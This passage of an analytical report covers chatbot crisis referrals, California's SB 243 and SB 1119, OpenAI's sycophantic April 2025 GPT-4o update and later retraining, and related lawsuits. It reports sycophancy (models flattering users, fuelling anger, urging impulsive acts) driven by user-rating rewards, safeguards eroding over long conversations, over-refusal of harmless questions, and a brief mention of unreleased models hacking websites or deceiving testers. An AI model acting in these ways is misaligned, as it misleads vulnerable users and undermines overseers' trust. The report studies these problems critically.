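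Helplines' accountability for a single conversation is equally hard to reproduce with a chatbot. After a 988 counsellor has emergency services sent, a supervisor can review the decision with them, ask what else they tried and arrange more training. A model can't reliably explain why it gave a particular reply. The company can retrain the model, but that changes its answers to everyone else too, so the company has to check that the fix hasn't made other conversations worse.

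## Referring users to human help

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies to refer suicidal users of companion chatbots to a crisis service. A company can easily show a helpline number and count how often it did so, but finding out whether anyone called, or whether the call helped, is much harder.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that directs users to a service such as a hotline or text line if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The company must publish the protocol's details on its website.

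The law defines a companion chatbot as a system capable of meeting a user's "social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how a company markets it, it probably covers both apps marketed as companions and general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, although one California Legislature analysis contrasted the two. Anthropic has published a protocol whose title closely follows the law's wording, which suggests the company isn't relying on an exemption.

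SB 243's duty to refer applies only to suicide and self-harm. If the woman with the quarrel mentions the man in the doorway, the law doesn't require anyone to tell her about a domestic abuse helpline.

From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued and what protocols they use. The number of notices will be hard to interpret, because it could rise when more users are in danger or when a company starts showing notices in response to harmless remarks. An earlier draft of the bill would have produced more informative reports. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required counts of how often companies detected suicidal thoughts and how often chatbots brought up the subject, along with regular outside audits. Lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, one of several changes that led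 some supporters to withdraw their backing.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Users have no such right under Illinois's therapy ban or New York's companion law. A plaintiff would still have to link the injury to a breach, which could be difficult because the law doesn't specify how reliably a protocol must work.

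SB 1119, the 2026 law on children and companion chatbots, adds a second step for users under 18 from July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a referral to a crisis service. If the company finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar helpline. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies would have to alert parents, but the text lets them choose the helpline option instead. Once a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable.

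### How a chatbot makes a referral

Suppose someone asks for help with a resignation letter and adds that nothing will matter after Friday. The company may have trained the chatbot's own model to recognise such warning signs, or it may use a separate classifier that estimates from the conversation how likely the user is to be at risk. If the estimate is above a threshold the company has chosen, the product shows a message. The message might name a helpline or include a button that rings it. Some products also alert a parent or friend.

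Anthropic both trains Claude to suggest human help and runs a small classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thinking, including in fiction. If the classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. The banner may also offer a five-minute safety-planning tool made by Koko, a mental-health non-profit. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner won't appear again for about two hours. Common Sense Media (2026) found that users could call or text 988 from within Claude.

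OpenAI has relied more on the model's own replies. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in the UK and to an online directory elsewhere. A referral within a reply can fit the conversation better than a banner, but it depends on safety training that can weaken over a long conversation. Separate classifiers can fail too, as OpenAI found when the ones it used to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious it was.

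Some warning signs are clear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. If someone wrote about suicide on Monday and asked about the dose of a medicine on Thursday, ChatGPT could use the note to answer more carefully. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases, the change improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The company keeps the notes for a limited time, but some users may object to it keeping any record of a crisis.

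In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults nominate a contact for ChatGPT to alert if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the contact must be an adult and accept within a week. If automated systems detect a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, ideally within an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no transcript. Parents can get similar alerts about teenagers whose accounts are linked to theirs.

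A message from ChatGPT to a friend is much less frightening than a police visit, and the user has agreed to it in advance. But an hour is a long time in an emergency, and the loneliest users may have nobody to nominate. A live transfer, in which a counsellor took over the same chat, could be faster. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it offers this, although OpenAI said in 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT.

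### Whether people use the referral

A referral helps only if the person contacts the service and benefits from it. Suppose a company shows 10,000 notices, 5% of the recipients contact a helpline, and half of those benefit. The notices have then helped 250 people. If the company shows another 10,000 notices to people who were never in danger, the number of notices it reports to California doubles, but it still helps about 250 people.

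Even people who go looking for a helpline often don't contact it. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test on the Dutch helpline's website. Although 70% have high scores for suicidal thoughts, fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Chatbot users may be even less likely to follow a referral, because they came to talk to a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have published test scores for their crisis responses, but their accounts of these systems don't include how many people who saw a referral used it.

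Researchers have tried to increase the use of crisis services by asking people why they don't want to call. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial of this idea on a mental-health app then run by Koko. The researchers randomly assigned users to two groups as they opened the app, and included those whose posts a classifier flagged as signs of a crisis. The treatment group got a short automated exercise about barriers to using the crisis services that the app recommended. If someone thinks her problems aren't serious enough, for example, such an exercise might tell her that people often call helplines without being in immediate danger.

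The trial relied on people's own reports of whether they had used a crisis service. This could make the exercise look more effective than it was, since people may not like to admit that they ignored encouragement to call. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, applied a similar approach to social media, where platforms often show hotline numbers automatically when someone searches for a word such as "suicide". They noted that little research had examined whether young people use these numbers.

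Chatbot companies could run much larger trials. If 10% of people normally followed a referral, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week, and a trial would need less than 1% of them. Everyone could still get the ordinary referral, and researchers could later ask people how they were as well as whether they had called.

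If more people followed referrals, helplines would need more staff. Since its launch, 988 has averaged somewhat more than 100,000 contacts a week. If a tenth of those 1.2 million ChatGPT users were American and all of them contacted 988, its workload would roughly double. Everyone who contacted it could then wait longer, including people who had never used a chatbot.

### When a referral feels like abandonment

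Referrals can also upset people, especially when the chatbot refuses to continue the conversation. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 professionals, mostly clinicians, and 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support. They then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. The participants were volunteers, and the refusals they rated came mainly from online complaints, so the study can't show how often refusals do harm.

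On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07. Both averages are close to neutral, and the gap is too small to mean much in a sample this size. In both groups, people rated the long-term effects as better than the immediate ones. One user became angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it was right. He lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, which made the advice much easier to follow.

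Other users found referrals patronising or useless. One was talking about how alcohol affected him as he got older when the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He already knew he could, and he began to wonder what the system might do with what he'd told it. A disabled woman said that suggestions such as taking a walk could add to her distress. A referral to 988 was no use to her because she already avoided the service, fearing a loss of privacy and a visit from the police.

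One clinician said that giving someone only a crisis number might make it seem that "the AI is hanging up on them". But the clinicians generally still favoured referral, because they didn't trust a chatbot to handle a crisis and couldn't predict how a distressed person would interpret its other replies. They suggested asking the person which of two services they would prefer and checking later whether they had made contact. Some users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before deciding that they were in danger.

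A refusal can also lead users to switch to another chatbot. After ChatGPT turned her away, one participant moved to Gemini, which she found less deep but more willing to help. A company can reduce this risk by showing a helpline number and letting the conversation continue, as Claude's banner does. How safe this is depends on what the chatbot says next.

### Better wording and better scores

When a chatbot has to refuse, more considerate wording might help. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) designed refusals with four parts: a gentle refusal that acknowledges the person, a short calming or self-help step, a choice of suitable services, and a brief supportive ending. They based these parts on methods such as psychological first aid and safety planning. The refusals cover suicide and self-harm, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes.

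The researchers gave written instructions for this format to Qwen 3.5 27B, a model that anyone can download, and tested it on 500 prompts. A larger AI model judged whether each reply refused the request, used a psychological technique, named an outside service and was relevant. The average score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100, and the share of replies that named an outside service rose from 65% to 95%.

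This improvement is partly built into the test, because the instructions told the model to include a service and the judge gave credit for including one. The test therefore shows that the model can follow the format, which is useful, but not that the format helps anyone. The researchers chose the judge by comparing its ratings of 50 replies with those of two people, and found moderate to substantial agreement. They state that the scores aren't evidence of users' safety, which would require a study of real people.

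The instructions also made the model refuse more harmless questions that look dangerous. On a separate set of such questions, it refused 24% of the time, compared with 12% under a basic instruction to be helpful.

The team also fine-tuned the model, training it further on 14 handwritten responses matched to thousands of prompts. The model then named an outside service in nearly every reply, but its replies became less relevant. It treated some harmless questions as crises and mistook some victims for people planning violence. If it misjudged the woman with the quarrel in this way, it might urge her to control her own anger. That reply could score well because it included a referral, even if it was insulting and useless to her.

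### False alarms when danger is rare

In the earlier example of automatic police visits, most flags were wrong because danger was rare. A company can change that share by moving the threshold. Take a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. Let s be the share of those people whom the detector catches, f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, and p the share at risk. The proportion of flags that are correct is

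p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With invented error rates, three possible settings of the threshold would give these results:

| Setting | Correct flags | False alarms | At-risk users missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 1,425 | 19,970 | 75 | 7% |
| Middle: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 1,200 | 1,997 | 300 | 38% |
| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 750 | 100 | 750 | 88% |

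The loose setting seems reasonable for a banner that people can dismiss, but it is far too loose for messaging people's friends, because 14 out of 15 messages would be mistakes. A company can set several thresholds, showing a banner at the lowest and sending an alert at the highest, after a person reviews the case. SB 1119 similarly reserves its second step for credible and imminent threats.

With 800 million users, even the strict setting would produce about 680,000 flags a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take some 1,400 full-time staff. If only 1% of users had nominated a contact, and they were no more likely than others to be flagged, 14 reviewers could handle their flags. This may be one reason OpenAI can have a small team review its alerts.

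The 0.15% figure is uncertain for the same reason. If the measurement system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the figure. The figure could also be too low, because a count of explicit signs misses people who hide how they feel. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate that may change materially.

### Whether liability makes companies refer too early

Critics argue that companies facing lawsuits will protect themselves by referring people to human help too readily. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that rules like those in SB 243 may encourage standard responses that are easy to defend in court but poorly suited to the person.

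The incentive is easy to describe. Let B be the benefit of referring someone who is at risk, and C the cost of an unnecessary referral. A referral is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is now the chance that this particular user is at risk. If B is 100 times C, the chatbot should refer anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being at risk. Lawsuits make it more costly for the company to miss someone, but rarely punish it for annoying someone who was fine. If they made a miss ten times as costly as it should be, the company would start referring people at about 0.1%.

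The wording of SB 243 supports the criticism. The law requires a referral whenever a user "expresses suicidal ideation", however mild or long-standing the thoughts are, and it counts notices but doesn't measure whether they helped. Anthropic says that it would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone who could use it. But a company that cared only about its users might choose the same policy, since an unneeded banner does so little harm. Companies also referred users before the law passed. OpenAI described its practice two months earlier, although it could already have been worried about lawsuits. In the earlier audit of 41 models, 85% of replies to mental-health questions recommended a professional, mostly in situations that SB 243 doesn't cover.

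Supporters of stronger duties reply that companies have done too little. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored both California laws, says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam Raine, six times as often as he did. The formula can also support this side, because without liability a company may bear only a small part of the harm when it fails to refer someone who needs help. If it bore a tenth of the harm it should, it would not refer users until the risk reached about 9%. Lawsuits would then lower a threshold that was too high.

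Both sides could be right about different parts of the product. Fear of lawsuits probably does lead companies to show more helpline numbers, because doing so is cheap and easy to prove in court. That fear may do much less to improve the rest of the conversation, which is harder and matters more. A company that ends the conversation after a referral goes further than SB 243's referral duty requires.

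SB 1119 gives companies a better incentive. It requires them to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a problem. Families can sue if a failure to take those measures causes actual harm, so showing a helpline number isn't a complete defence. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements too prescriptive and burdensome, according to a California Assembly analysis, but OpenAI supported the law. The standard of "reasonable measures" leaves a lot for courts to decide, and cautious companies may still have their chatbots refuse to discuss distress with children at all.

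## OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT

Unlike a crisis banner, behavioural training tries to improve the whole conversation. OpenAI's work on ChatGPT in 2025 is an unusually well-documented attempt to do this. In April the company accidentally made ChatGPT more sycophantic. By October it had retrained the chatbot with clinicians' help and published figures on the results. But OpenAI decided what counted as a good reply and ran most of the tests itself.

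### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

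User ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

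An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an honest reply to the woman scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest reply: 8 × (1 − w) + 5 × w

flattering reply: 5 × (1 − w) + 9 × w

At a weight of 0.2, the honest reply outscores the flattering one by 7.4 to 5.8, but at 0.5 it scores lower, 6.5 to 7. The flattering reply scores higher once the weight passes about 0.43, even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

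OpenAI blamed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is a particular problem for personal advice because the woman can rate a reply within seconds, but it may take her months to find out whether leaving was a good idea.

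The company's checks before launch didn't stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Testing with more users probably wouldn't have helped, because people tend to prefer sycophantic replies, as Cheng and colleagues also found in their conflict experiment.

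OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user ratings were good. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its safety work. The rollback shows that behavioural training lets a company correct every user's chatbot within days, though the same central control had let one mistake reach all of them over a weekend.

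### Helping users decide

In early August 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving verdicts on high-stakes personal decisions. If a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, to take OpenAI's example, ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons. This is close to how a Samaritans volunteer works. It amounts to a narrow scope limit that OpenAI enforces through training, since users can still discuss the decision for as long as they like.

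The change makes sense for a chatbot that has heard only one side. But a list of pros and cons might give the man in the doorway no more weight than their shared flat. A less direct style also may not make people more independent. In the British trial, people followed GPT-4o's advice about as often whether or not its instructions called for concrete suggestions.

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model a few days later. OpenAI reported that it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies. The company had trained it with a method called safe completions, which teaches a model to help as much as it safely can. If someone asks how to come off a medicine, for example, the model might explain why stopping suddenly is dangerous but not give a schedule of doses.

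Later that month, OpenAI gave an example of GPT-5's remaining weaknesses. If a person who felt invincible after two nights without sleep enthusiastically said they could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore the idea with them, which could reinforce it. OpenAI was working on an update that would make ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and tell the person to rest first.

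### How the October retraining worked

In October, OpenAI described its method as five steps. The first was to define the problem in detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. These describe what sensitive conversations look like and which replies are good or bad. The guide on emotional reliance, for instance, separates healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot.

The company then measured how often such conversations happened and how the model handled them, using tests, real conversations and research with users. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI next trained the model further and changed the product, for example by adding reminders to take a break. It then measured again and repeated the process where necessary.

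More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the retraining. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, as the experts behind Therabot had done. Others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI also revised the Model Spec to make some goals more explicit, including respecting users' real-world relationships and paying attention to indirect signs of suicidal thinking.

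In one published example, a user likes talking to AI more than to real people. The retrained model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. This seems a good reply because it doesn't scold the user, and the user's answer might reveal why other people have become hard to talk to. But it also keeps the conversation going, which may not be ideal for someone who already talks to ChatGPT all evening.

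### What the figures measure

OpenAI estimated that the model fell short of the desired behaviour 65–80% less often after retraining. The company reported results for three kinds of conversation.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
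| Fewer poor replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Automated score on hard cases, August's GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated score on hard cases, after retraining | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fewer poor replies on hard cases according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The percentages in the first row are small, but 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the 0.07% who show signs of psychosis or mania amount to 560,000 people. The columns shouldn't be added together, because some people appear in more than one category. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed these signs every week, but several million if many of them were new each week.

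Counting messages makes the problem look smaller still. About 500 of every million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the old model handled a tenth of those badly (an invented rate), it would give 50 poor replies per million messages, and a 65% reduction would leave about 18. A company could accurately say, both before and after the reduction, that it handled more than 99.99% of messages properly.

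OpenAI reported its main result as a relative reduction, without publishing the rate of poor replies in ordinary use. A 65% fall could be a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The comparison is with a version of GPT-5 from 15 August, which OpenAI had just made warmer after users complained that the original was too formal. If the warmer tone had made the model worse in these conversations, part of the October improvement only reversed that decline.

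OpenAI picked the hard cases because they were likely to produce bad replies, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of suicidal users. Hard cases are useful for comparing two models, since both would score close to 100% on an easy test. But they can exaggerate an improvement if the company chose them mainly because the old model failed on them.

The improvement also looks smaller when people do the grading. On the automated tests, the share of poor replies fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and 94% for reliance. Clinicians found falls of 39–52%, and they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. If August's GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o, as OpenAI reported, they would presumably have found a smaller gap between the two versions of GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differed. But the clinicians' figures are probably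 the better estimate, since an automated grader that applies OpenAI's guides will favour a model trained on those guides.

The clinicians didn't always agree with one another. Any two of them reached the same verdict on a reply 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and the usual correction is

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

If clinicians marked half of all replies as poor, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they marked only a fifth as poor, chance agreement would be 68%, and the corrected figure would be between 0.09 and 0.28, close to the figure for the British trial's experts when they graded advice for harmfulness. A compliance score of 92% therefore measures how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply, and a sizeable minority of clinicians might disagree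 with that definition in any given case.

These figures measure rare emergencies and unhealthy attachment, so they don't cover the woman with the quarrel unless she mentions suicide or has stopped seeing her friends. They can't show how often ChatGPT still tells people to leave their partners, although many more users probably ask whether they should.

The figures also date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced that version of GPT-5. OpenAI said it would test all later releases for emotional reliance and for emergencies that don't involve suicide, but warned that its definitions would change, so later scores might not be comparable. In 2026 it reported gains from giving ChatGPT notes on earlier signs of danger, but it also measured those gains on its own difficult cases.

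### What outside testers found

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer, but outside testing before the October retraining was less favourable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and GPT-5. It judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. The difference of 11 replies could partly be chance, and the group tested the models directly, without ChatGPT's extra safeguards. OpenAI also used different prompts and a different definition of harm, so both findings could be right.

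The British trial found far fewer harmful replies than the campaign group did, but it covered short conversations between GPT-4o and members of the public, while the campaign group was deliberately looking for failures. Neither test shows how the October model responds to a distressed person who has been typing for three hours.

### Long conversations

OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. A test made up of single questions can't detect this problem because it checks only the first reply, before the safeguards weaken.

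For the October retraining, OpenAI built a new set of long conversations from real situations, choosing ones that were likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations. It also compared models on long conversations in which someone asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and found that the October version was safer and its safety declined less as the conversation went on.

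This is a real improvement on testing one message at a time. But if 95% is the share of entire conversations that go well, one difficult conversation in 20 still goes wrong. Replies to requests for suicide instructions are also easier to grade than other kinds of drift. Suppose ChatGPT starts by asking the woman careful questions, but by midnight is calling her partner an abuser because she has called him one thirty times. Each reply may look acceptable on its own.

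### What users lost

Some users lost a chatbot they liked because of the retraining. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With 800 million users, that is about 800,000 people, some of whom thought of GPT-4o as a friend or partner. The withdrawal is one of the events in a study by Do and colleagues of how users' distress changes after companion platforms change.

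The case for withdrawing GPT-4o is that the people most attached to it may also have been most at risk from it. Clinicians judged that the October model gave 42% fewer poor replies in conversations showing emotional reliance. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available, the users who most needed the retrained model would have been less likely to use it than others. But the clinicians' ratings don't measure the loss felt by users who were attached to GPT-4o, and those users may find the new replies cold even when clinicians prefer them.

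From September 2025 OpenAI also routed sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer. People could keep using GPT-4o for most purposes, while a newer model responded when they showed signs of distress. In principle, routing is a good compromise, because a user routed by mistake still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than a refusal would.

Some users who had chosen GPT-4o found a different model replying, often just after they had said something personal. This probably feels a little like a helpline volunteer handing over the phone without warning. A visible notice with a sentence of explanation would reduce the surprise, but it might also teach people to hide their distress to keep the model they wanted, as some helpline callers do to avoid a visit from the police.

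### The rule on licensed advice

In early November 2025, while OpenAI was training ChatGPT to handle personal questions better, several outlets reported that it would no longer give legal, medical or financial advice. They had misread a sentence in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which forbade using the company's services for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a suitable professional was involved, and gave law and medicine as examples.

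PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* traced the story to one report by the outlet Nexta, which others repeated without checking. OpenAI had merged several sets of rules into one on 29 October, and the restriction looked new to anyone reading the merged version. David McSweeney, a search consultant, found it in an archived copy from March. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on medical AI, denied that ChatGPT's behavior had changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

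ChatGPT kept answering after OpenAI amended its usage policies. Yona reported in *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice* that it would still draft a contract, with a suggestion to consult a lawyer. The usage policies are terms that OpenAI's customers accept, while training determines what the model writes, so OpenAI can forbid a customer to do something without training the model to refuse it.

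The old wording left it unclear who was providing the advice. If the woman asked ChatGPT how to get a court order against her partner, a literal reader might conclude that she had broken the rules. McSweeney read the rule more sensibly, as meaning that people shouldn't use ChatGPT's answers to advise someone else. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) supports his reading. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice unless a professional is involved, and forbids customers to imply that the AI has professional credentials. It took effect on 20 November 2026, although OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't list the new wording among the main changes.

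Under the current rule, the woman can ask ChatGPT about a court order, but a developer who builds a divorce adviser on OpenAI's model must involve a lawyer or risk losing access to the model. Relationship advice needs no licence, so the rule doesn't cover an app that only tells people whether to break up.

The rule probably protects OpenAI more than it protects users. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's alert to clients, described the changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reported that AI companies were shifting responsibility to their users. The rule has some value if it stops untrained developers from selling a chatbot that acts as a doctor. But it binds OpenAI's customers, and ChatGPT itself can give the same tailored advice with no professional involved.

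At least one lawsuit challenges that gap. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. If a court agreed, OpenAI's terms might matter much less than what the model wrote.

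### How outsiders could enforce good behaviour

Few laws set a standard for how a chatbot should advise an adult, so enforcers have mostly relied on older rules about negligence and false claims. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI on the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main accusation is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints cite encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and support for delusions, and describe sycophancy as a way to keep users engaged and dependent. Florida had made similar claims in June, the same month that several states subpoenaed the company (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

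Deception is easier to prove than bad advice. A state has to show that OpenAI promised something untrue, and can demand internal test results to do so, but it doesn't have to define the right answer to the woman's question. But a company can reduce its risk by promising less. OpenAI's claim of 65–80% fewer poor replies is specific enough for a state to check, while a competitor that publishes nothing leaves much less to check. If courts punish only false claims, they could discourage companies from publishing the figures that outsiders need.

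Private lawsuits can target the product's design as well as its marketing. Bernard and Hendrix report that the campaign group Tech Justice Law and its partners, which had already filed a dozen suits, filed four more in San Francisco that week. A California court is handling many of the suits together. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one of the new cases concerns a 15-year-old who died. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another suit, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT's mixture of medical and spiritual advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. All of these claims are still allegations.

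Plaintiffs will have to show that the replies caused the harm, which is difficult when someone was already ill or in distress. They may also cite the October retraining as proof that OpenAI could have built a safer product sooner. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, because that might discourage companies from making improvements, but the rule doesn't apply to every kind of claim. OpenAI's account of the April update is different because it describes the company launching a model that some of its testers had doubts about, and plaintiffs can ask for the internal messages from that week.

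Courts are also slow and deal mainly with severe harm. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about four days, while a lawsuit can take years. A woman who leaves a decent partner on ChatGPT's advice probably has no case, since she has no medical bill to show for it. Lawsuits can make companies more careful about suicide and drug doses, but they may do little about everyday flattery.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate before anyone sues. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to report how they limit harm to users, especially children, what they tell users and parents about risks, and how they enforce their own rules. The FTC issued those orders for a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for evidence, each over 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the demands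 cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the agency also planned to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation, which began that summer, to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

Curi links these demands mainly to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing, not to personal advice. Still, documents about safeguards and marketing could show whether a company's promises to distressed users matched its own test results. The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has made no false claim. It must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. Sycophancy could conceivably meet that test, since people struggle to notice it and tend to like it. But the agency would need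 evidence of actual injury, which hardly anyone has collected for ordinary advice.

Regular outside testing could catch a bad update much sooner. Testers could run the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues used through every new version of ChatGPT on the day of its release. They might have caught the April update within hours by noticing a sudden rise in how often the model sided with people whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. Companies would learn to do well on any fixed set of posts, so the testers would have to keep some secret and replace them often. They would also need to check that the model hadn't simply started disagreeing with everyone.

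Finding rare failures takes far more tests. If a model fails badly in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who runs 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. The tester would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which is 600,000 messages if each conversation has 200. Another model could play the user, but it might not behave much like a desperate person.

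A regulator could require companies to run an outside test before every major update and publish the score, without setting a pass mark. A false score would then be a deceptive claim, which the FTC and the states already know how to prosecute. Judges would not have to rule on the advice itself, such as whether a user should leave her partner.

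## Anthropic's training of Claude on relationship advice

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of the ordinary personal questions that OpenAI's figures leave out. The company had counted how often Claude flattered people who asked what to do, found the most cases in relationship advice, and changed how it trained its next models.

### How often Claude flattered people

Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Keeping only unique users left about 639,000 conversations. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, roughly 6%, in which people asked what they should do, such as "Should I take this job?", rather than a general question about the job market. Health and careers each made up just over a quarter of these 37,657 conversations, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

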